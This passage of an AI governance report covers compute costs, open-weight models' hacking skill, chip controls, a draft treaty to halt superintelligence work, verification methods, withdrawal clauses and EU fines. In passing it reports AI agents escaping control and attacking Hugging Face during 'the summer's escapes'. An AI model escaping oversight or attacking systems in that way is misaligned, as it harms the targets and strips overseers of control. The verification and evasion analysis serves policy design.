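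Any such pair can mislead, because some developers are more efficient than others, and a model that learned from another's answers gets part of its ability from compute that is not counted in its own total. The example below therefore uses the cautious rate of 1.8 and, for comparison, an assumed rate of 3. It follows a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of 2026, in a 90-day run. Each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

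| | Compute for the same ability | H100 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $210 million |
| End of 2029, falling 1.8-fold a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,500 | $36 million |
| End of 2029, falling 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | $8 million |

The rent leaves out staff, data and failed runs, and the table assumes that chips get no cheaper. Even so, by 2029 a well-funded start-up could afford a project that only a giant company or a rich state could afford in 2026. At the faster rate, perhaps a large university could too. The model would no longer be at the frontier, unless a treaty had frozen the frontier. But it could still do any harm it could have done in 2026, except where defences had improved.

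This is different from the better-known estimate in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running a trained model on the benchmark, not the cost of training it. Applied to training, it would cut the $210 million to less than $100,000 in three years, and nothing in the data on training costs above supports such a fall.

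Scher and colleagues accept that models will become more and more capable under a fixed limit on compute. They would also restrict some research on training methods, which is much harder to count than chips.

### Weights that anyone can download

A country outside the agreement doesn't need to train its own model if someone else publishes the weights of one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking skill. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

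In the institute's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a single flaw. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor.

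Moonshot's models show that a lag behind the top American models can offer little protection. In July, American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, and five months later anyone with suitable hardware could download a model about as good at these particular attacks.

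A recall doesn't work on a model whose weights people have already downloaded. If the European Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could delete its files and ask websites to do the same, but the copies on private computers would still work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

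Market rules fail for a related reason. They work on sellers that could lose customers, but someone who downloads a model for free may not be anyone's customer. The EU can fine a bank that runs a banned model, but it would have to find a criminal who runs one before it could act. It can also require developers to test a model before publishing the weights, and a developer with a large European business would probably comply. A developer with no European revenue could ignore the requirement, and people in Europe could still download its model.

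Only the developer's home government can reliably prevent a model's publication. To prevent misuse by criminals, an agreement must therefore bind the countries with developers able and willing to publish a dangerous model, which are currently mainly China and the United States. These two governments could in principle agree to prevent publication, but neither seems eager to. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep restrictions on Chinese open models out of the talks because they fear China would leave. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US officials debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk also leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

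There are decent reasons for this reluctance. Open models let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines, and no foreign government can shut them down overnight, the way Fable 5 was switched off. They also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

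Security updates illustrate the critic's point. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Users are protected only if they install the update before someone develops such an attack.

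### How much chip control makes up for

Controls on chips do nothing about a model already on someone's disk. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fit on three servers with eight H100s apiece, which would rent for about $72 an hour at the price used above. The model is too large for a laptop, but a criminal gang could easily afford to run it. Smaller models need less hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

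The controls can delay the next model. American limits on computing power could lengthen the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more, according to a report summarised on the page of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same report forecast that the next GLM model would slip from November into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If these forecasts are right, defenders would gain a few more months to repair software before attackers could use the next open model against it. Scarce chips also limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run at once, which matters more for an operation with hundreds of agents than for a single break-in.

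Chip control also reduces the number of governments that have to agree. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, five states could deny any other country the chips to train a frontier model, whether or not that country had signed. If China joined them and held back its own chips, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy 32,000 H100s or their equivalent. This is the best answer to the fear that a small country could undo a pact between large ones. Scher and colleagues rely on it, since frontier development still takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips.

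This answer becomes weaker as training runs need fewer chips. Even by the low estimate, smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 H100s into China through 2025. That would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 32,000 chips each, or more than 240 of 1,200 chips each.

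## Who can check compliance, and who can punish a breach?

Nine training runs on smuggled chips would undo a treaty only if nobody found them or nobody could make the country responsible stop. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 is the fullest text that tries to provide for both detection and enforcement. Its 15 articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, but to draft it they had to decide who would inspect what and who would act on the findings, which shorter proposals can leave open.

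### A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

The draft bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much in 2023, so no company could train anything on the scale of a current frontier model. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit in mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using them, because many have open weights that nobody can recall, but caps further training at 10²³ FLOP per model.

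Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer shows its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing. The run may use only training methods on an approved list. Anyone can do smaller runs without permission.

To enforce these limits, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites. After that, they would update their lists every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and count broken chips as working until officials had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips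 from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in three years one H100 could do what 27 can do now, and a threshold of 16 chips would no longer cover much of the training it covers now. The restrictions apply to research on better training methods, ways of spreading a run across many small sites, and faster chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But they concede that a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with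 ordinary computers might escape notice.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, starting with the United States and China as members, and it could admit others. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. If a member broke the rules, the council could order more monitoring, make that member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions.

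The council's voting rule is a serious weakness. The council decides by consensus whether to order a short-notice inspection and whether a member has broken the treaty, and the text makes no exception for a council member under suspicion. If the United States suspected a secret project in China, China could block the inspection and then block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two could get a similar result by letting each side demand a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote.

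As written, the draft relies on retaliation to restrain its two most important members, the United States and China. Any member with credible evidence may take Protective Action, and the council reviews it only afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so each government might reasonably doubt that the other would attack. It is more credible to threaten a milder response, such as resuming training at home or applying the trade pressure that Goldstein and Salib recommend.

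The draft also allows attacks on countries that never signed it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously an armed attack.

### Two signatures or many

The United States and China could do much of this without other countries. They could cap training at home, station inspectors in each other's data centres and jointly approve medium-sized training runs. That would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute.

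The United States and China could not track new chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that Beijing helped to run, since Beijing claims the island. Taiwan is also outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

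Registration would only work if almost every country that has AI chips took part. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in 12 days, and 100 could do so in under four months. Universities and medium-sized companies in many countries could afford clusters of this size. With a higher limit, fewer countries would have to sign. The same 1,000 chips would take more than three years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites. But that limit would also let companies train models with 100 times as much compute, which the treaty is meant to prevent because of the danger.

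The research restrictions need the widest membership because a new training method can spread without any physical shipment, for example in a paper that is published in São Paulo and available in Shanghai the same day.

### What satellites can find

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm that the work a country declares is what it claims to be, and that the country has no undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. The study draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

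Hidden data centres are easiest to find when they are large. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and power lines that supply such a site, and the heat it gives off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The smallest cluster that would have to be registered under their treaty draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

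Even at a site that satellites can find, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. The draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council orders an inspection, so inspectors would usually arrive in time to collect evidence but not to prevent the run. That may be enough if one forbidden model is only a small step towards superintelligence.

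Satellite images expose little sensitive information, but they also show little about what the chips are doing. Power use alone can't identify a data centre, because an aluminium smelter can use as much, so someone must inspect the site in person.

Records of chip sales help find sites that satellites miss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose that firms document each chip transfer along the supply chain, and that factories be monitored through inspections, cameras and audits. These records would reveal who buys chips and how many a factory makes, information that companies prefer to keep private. They would be little help in finding chips smuggled before the records began.

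### Inside the data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. The last column of the table lists the secrets that each method most obviously puts at risk.

| Method | How it would work | What is missing | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Trustworthy designs; insecure chips may need replacing | Almost anything the chips do |
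| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Suitable devices and ways to analyse the data | Model weights, code and training data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and repeat samples of it | Reliable tests and secure computers to run them | Code and data in the samples |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | No new technology | Whatever the informant knows |
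| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No new technology | Trade secrets, if the questions stray |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | No new technology | Anything the agency can steal |

Checks that rely on sensors are technically demanding. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s reports that it spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors rerun a sample of this work on computers that both countries trust, and get the same answers. They then estimate how much power all the declared work should have used and compare the estimate with the meter reading. At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, 4% of the site's capacity could complete a forbidden run in that month. The estimate would therefore have to be accurate to within a few per cent, and Baker and colleagues list modelling power use among the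 unsolved problems. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the site could not break the rule in a month even with all its chips.

As a cruder check, inspectors could fit slow cables between a site's chips. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so the site could still serve customers but not train models. Inspectors would see no code or data, but the owner could not use the same chips for permitted training.

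Features built into the chips could leave the smallest margin for error, but each country would have to trust them. China would worry that American-designed chips reported more than the treaty required, and the United States would worry about the same thing with Huawei's chips. If the features could also switch chips off, as the draft treaty permits, a hostile government might use them to cripple an economy. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Less secure versions might take only months.

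Human inspectors also pose a confidentiality problem. The draft treaty forbids them to carry storage devices out of a data centre, but a skilled engineer who has read a rival's training code will remember the best ideas in it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal to help the other, and the more trust it needed.

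Governments could start soonest with whistleblowers and interviews, which are simple and have precedents. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each member of a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 87% with 200 staff and about 18% with 20. A government could make exposure much less likely by selecting loyal staff and threatening their families. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

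Combining several imperfect verification methods can make detection much more likely. Three methods that each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together detect seven out of eight, if they failed for unrelated reasons. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until they are developed and tested much further.

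These checks all concern what is being trained on chips. Checking what finished models are doing is harder. Scher and colleagues considered it less urgent in August 2025 because it was not obvious that the models of the time could advance AI research much by themselves. Now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, a treaty might also need to monitor how companies use the models they already have. After the summer's escapes, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents had done, even with full access to their messages, which suggests that such monitoring would be difficult.

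### How a country leaves

A treaty also has to say how members can withdraw. Finke compares eight earlier agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending no earlier than 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many members reject its withdrawal |
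| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arms, 1991 | Six months | Nobody; it expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
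| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year, or longer during a war | Nobody |

Most of the arms treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as six months, but Article X requires only three. Leaving out the exit clause would not necessarily keep states in, because international treaty law sometimes lets a state withdraw when circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider came close to overtaking the members.

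His four-month notice period is meant for that case and matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Suppose an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit starts building a data centre on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. Members that give notice on 1 January can resume training just as the outsider begins. With the 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft, they would have to wait until the following January, eight months after the outsider begins.

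The calculation assumes that members notice immediately. If they took six weeks to spot the building site, they would restart six weeks late, although the outsider's first run would also take time. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict when outsiders will expand. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Short notice is a disadvantage for members that want to stay, because a government tired of restraint could leave after four months with all its chips and engineers. Scher and colleagues worry more about this case. During their 12-month notice period, the departing country would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Washington or Beijing seems very unlikely to comply if it has already decided to race. Scher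 and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but those depend on the same immature technology as the chip-based checks.

None of the eight treaties defines when its goal has been met. This matters more for AI, because a permanent limit could mean giving up large benefits. Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out what progress on safety would justify raising the limit. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Because the end date is fixed, however, companies might spend the fifth year preparing for a burst of development.

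### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and colleagues published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. The review was the first to pool the statistical evidence on treaties across many fields. In *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview, Poirier says the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

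The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the researchers gave each result a score for how far it was from zero relative to its statistical uncertainty. The score indicates whether a treaty seems to have had an effect, but not how large the effect was, because even a small effect can score highly in a large study.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

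Among treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared those with and without four features: ways to complain, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a penalty, possibly because members could stop doing business with a member that cheated.

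This is discouraging for most existing AI agreements. The Council of Europe's convention relies on members reporting to one another, which most resembles the features that made no measurable difference. The draft superintelligence treaty includes penalties, but the two council members can veto the ones that would apply to them. A club that supplies chips in exchange for compliance looks more promising, because it would make an AI agreement somewhat like a trade deal.

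The review also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. The team's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by enforcement and by number of members in advance, so the researchers were probably not just searching the results for a pattern. But the link with size is only suggestive, because small groups may consist of countries that already agree, and countries may take their hardest problems to the UN.

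The evidence on arms control is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The review excluded treaties between only two countries, including most of the American and Soviet agreements that a deal between Washington and Beijing would resemble. Countries also choose which treaties to join. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the sceptics' view that states join the NPT because they do not want nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not restrain them. If that is right, a high rate of compliance is little evidence that the treaty works. But a treaty that stopped just two or three countries from building a bomb would have been worth having, and a statistical study could easily miss so few cases.

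AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make both checking and punishment harder. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, notes that critics of the analogy point to AI's many civilian uses, the role of private companies and the difficulty of detecting software. She still finds the history useful as a warning. In one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Both arrangements provided for inspectors, so better inspection alone cannot explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

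### A fine against a head start

A domestic regulator avoids the veto problem because the company it regulates has no vote on the outcome. The EU can demand a developer's records, test its model and fine it, though the developer can appeal to a court. Whether these powers deter a breach depends on what the developer would gain from the breach.

The developer with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €1.2 billion, which equals about 11 days' sales. Suppose it can release a model three months early by hiding a bad test result, and the lead raises its sales over those months by a fifth, or €2 billion. If half of that is profit, the company gains €1 billion by breaking the rule.

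The company also risks losing the market. If Europe provides a quarter of its sales, and half of that revenue is again profit, a year's exclusion would cost it €5 billion. The table multiplies each penalty by the chance that the EU detects the breach and imposes that penalty. All the inputs except the 3% are illustrative.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Expected fine | Expected cost of the fine and a year's exclusion |
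|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.12 billion | €0.62 billion |
| 25% | €0.3 billion | €1.55 billion |
| 50% | €0.6 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 90% | €1.08 billion | €5.58 billion |

If the company expects only a fine, it will hide the result unless the chance of punishment is above 83%. If it expects exclusion as well, a 16% chance is enough to deter it. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the threat to close the market, but that threat is less credible than the fine because European hospitals and banks would lose the model. If the EU detected the breach 60% of the time and always imposed the full fine, the company would expect to lose €0.72 billion, which is still less than its gain. Adding about a one-in-ten chance of exclusion after detection would be enough to deter it.

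Real fines may be lower than the maximum and arrive years later, which further weakens their deterrent effect. But a company might also lose customers when the breach becomes public, and executives who fear for their reputations may be more cautious than the calculation implies.

The AI Act fixes the size of the fine, so the EU can more easily raise the chance of detection. Doubling that chance from 25% to 50% deters as much as doubling the fine would, and the Commission can work towards this by hiring more evaluators and encouraging whistleblowers. But if the company thought a three-month lead would bring it €10 billion, it would break the rule even if it were certain to pay the fine and lose a year's European business. Only a government that could stop the training run or the release could then prevent the breach, and for most frontier developers that is the US or Chinese government.

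## How fast can each kind of agreement act, and can a small one grow?

Governments often take years to agree on a treaty, while developers usually train a frontier model in months. A treaty that gives governments the power to stop a training run is of little use for that run if it takes effect after the run has finished.

The table below dates the main arrangements described so far. Its last column uses an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4. The best models gained about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then they have gained about 14 points a year. The column applies these two rates from GPT-4's release in March 2023, so it leaves out earlier progress for the two oldest arrangements.

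| Arrangement | Proposed | Adopted | First duty or activity | Months from proposal | AI progress in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Restrictions applied at once | 0 | 0 |
| US–China dialogue | May 2026 | September 2026 | First session, September 2026 | 4 | 5 |
| Network of testing institutes | May 2024 | November 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 | 5 |
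| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Duties on developers, January 2026 | 12 | 14 |
| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026 | Not yet operating | 16 so far | 19 |
| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | August 2025 | First report, July 2026 | 21 | 25 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | Duties on frontier developers, August 2025 | 51 | At least 21 |
| Council of Europe convention | 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet in force | At least 47 so far | At least 40 |

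Only the American order, the Californian law and the EU's Act had put duties on developers by December 2026. The US federal government and California could each act alone, and the EU's 27 members had agreed decades earlier on how to make laws together. The US–China dialogue and the testing network started within six months, but neither requires its members to change anything.

The AI Act took longest partly because AI changed during the negotiations. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared and included no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties while negotiating. A law passed sooner would have lacked them, though it could have been amended later.

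Of the UN panel's 21 months, governments spent 11 settling its terms and another five and a half appointing its members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel then wrote its preliminary report in less than five months. The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but less than six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

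Another measure of AI progress makes the delay look larger. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of software task the best models can handle, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That would be a 30-fold increase over the panel's 21 months. METR's older estimate, a doubling about every seven months, would give an eightfold increase. Neither figure is precise, because METR has few long tasks and had timed people on only five of the 31 longest.

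Ratification can take longer than drafting. Forty-six member states, 11 other countries and the EU negotiated the Council of Europe's convention, according to Irish Tech News, and agreed on a text in about two years. But the convention needs five ratifications, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that follows the fifth. If four more signatories ratified tomorrow, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption.

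Delay harms some rules more than others. A compute threshold that governments agree on in 2026 and apply in 2030 may by then miss many of the models they were worried about, while a duty to report an escaped model within 24 hours will be as useful in 2030 as it is now.

### Changing a rule and undoing it

An agreement that took years to reach can sometimes be amended much faster. The European Commission proposed its first changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That took just over eight months, the equivalent of about 10 points on Epoch AI's index. The original Act took 39 months from proposal to taking effect.

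Lawmakers had a reason to hurry, because the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply six days later. The delay to those rules took effect immediately. The new bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, applied only from 2 December, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Companies need time to prepare for a new duty but not for a delay, so even an efficient legislature will usually loosen rules faster than it tightens them.

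The Act also has a quicker procedure for updating the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the number most likely to go out of date. The Commission can change it on its own unless the European Parliament or the member states object. An international agreement could give a technical body a similar power, but governments that distrust each other may want to approve each change.

An executive order is even faster to impose and to lift. After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the general ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

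Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, lasted longer, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day in office in January 2025. Trump signed his own order in June 2026, which the next president could revoke just as easily. It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

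A president can issue or reverse an executive order quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress or a foreign government's consent. This leaves few chances for opponents to block an order or for supporters to save it. Each vote or ratification that delays a law or treaty also makes it harder to repeal.

An order that can be undone quickly is useful when it was a mistake, as the one on Fable 5 arguably was, but it makes a government's promises harder to believe. If Washington offered to limit training by executive order, Beijing would have to consider whether the limit would last beyond January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. A treaty would be somewhat safer, although George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice and no Senate vote. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, which would be short by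 historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

### Three treaties that began small

People who want to start with a few countries usually expect others to join later. Three treaties are often cited to support this expectation, and the table shows how each began and spread.

| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
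| Who produced the text | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, July 1963 | The United States and the Soviet Union, in identical drafts of August 1967, which others then changed | A conference of several dozen states, September 1987 |
| Ratifications needed | The three drafters | Three sponsors and 40 others | 11, from states with two-thirds of world consumption |
| In force | October 1963 | March 1970 | January 1989 |
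| Parties today | About 125 | 191, counting North Korea | 198 |
| Important states outside at first | France and China | France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa | China and India |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American, British and Soviet governments finished the text in 11 days, and it took effect 77 days later. But they had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958 and could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. They succeeded when they left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Aircraft and radiation sensors could detect the other tests from abroad, so no country had to admit inspectors.

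More than 100 governments signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty within months. Most had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build them, so they gave up little, and their people wanted less radioactive fallout. France and China, which had the most to give up, never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

In AI, publishing open weights is the closest match to the nuclear tests banned in 1963, because anyone can see it. The United States and China could agree that their companies would not publish models above some level of hacking ability, and each could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors. Training and internal use are more like underground tests, which were harder to detect. Countries without a frontier developer could easily promise not to publish such models. But unlike the states that signed in 1963, they would lose something they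 use, because their hospitals and companies run open models developed elsewhere. The states most likely to refuse would again be those about to acquire the capability.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required more of the states that joined, because many of them could have built a bomb. The superpowers' drafts of 1967 left the article on inspections blank. In the bargaining that followed, other states won a promise of negotiations on disarmament, a review every five years and an initial term of 25 years. Members without nuclear weapons also got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Even so, West Germany ratified only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. France and China joined in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

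The shared interest that led the superpowers to back the treaty is only partly present in AI. In a study that Hatz cites, Boudreaux and colleagues consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But they have not agreed that other countries should be kept from building frontier models, and China has spent 2026 offering those countries help with AI.

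The bargain would also be harder to offer for AI, because a country can now download a capable model, whereas a country that wanted a reactor in 1970 had few suppliers. Advanced chips are scarcer than models and would make a better reward. But a country that gave up frontier training might fall behind in an entire industry, whereas one that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power.

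The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders the strongest reasons to join. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and its customers for refrigerators.

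Trade restrictions and ten extra years to comply were not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies had meanwhile found substitutes that did nearly the same job as CFCs.

The protocol also became stricter as it grew. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and less than three years later they agreed to end it. If members fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without a new ratification.

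A restriction on trade in chips could work in much the same way, but models are harder to stop at a border. The Montreal Protocol's members considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains would face the same problem. Countries also have no substitute that would give them the benefits of a more powerful model.

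An AI treaty also could not simply copy the protocol's rule for taking effect. If the rule required members to hold two-thirds of AI compute, the treaty could take effect with the United States as its only member. To make China's membership essential, the threshold would have to exceed the roughly 90% held by all countries other than China. But the United States and China together hold 82%, so they could not then bring the treaty into effect without others. Drafters who wanted both countries in from the beginning would have to name them as required members.

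### What a small start can prevent

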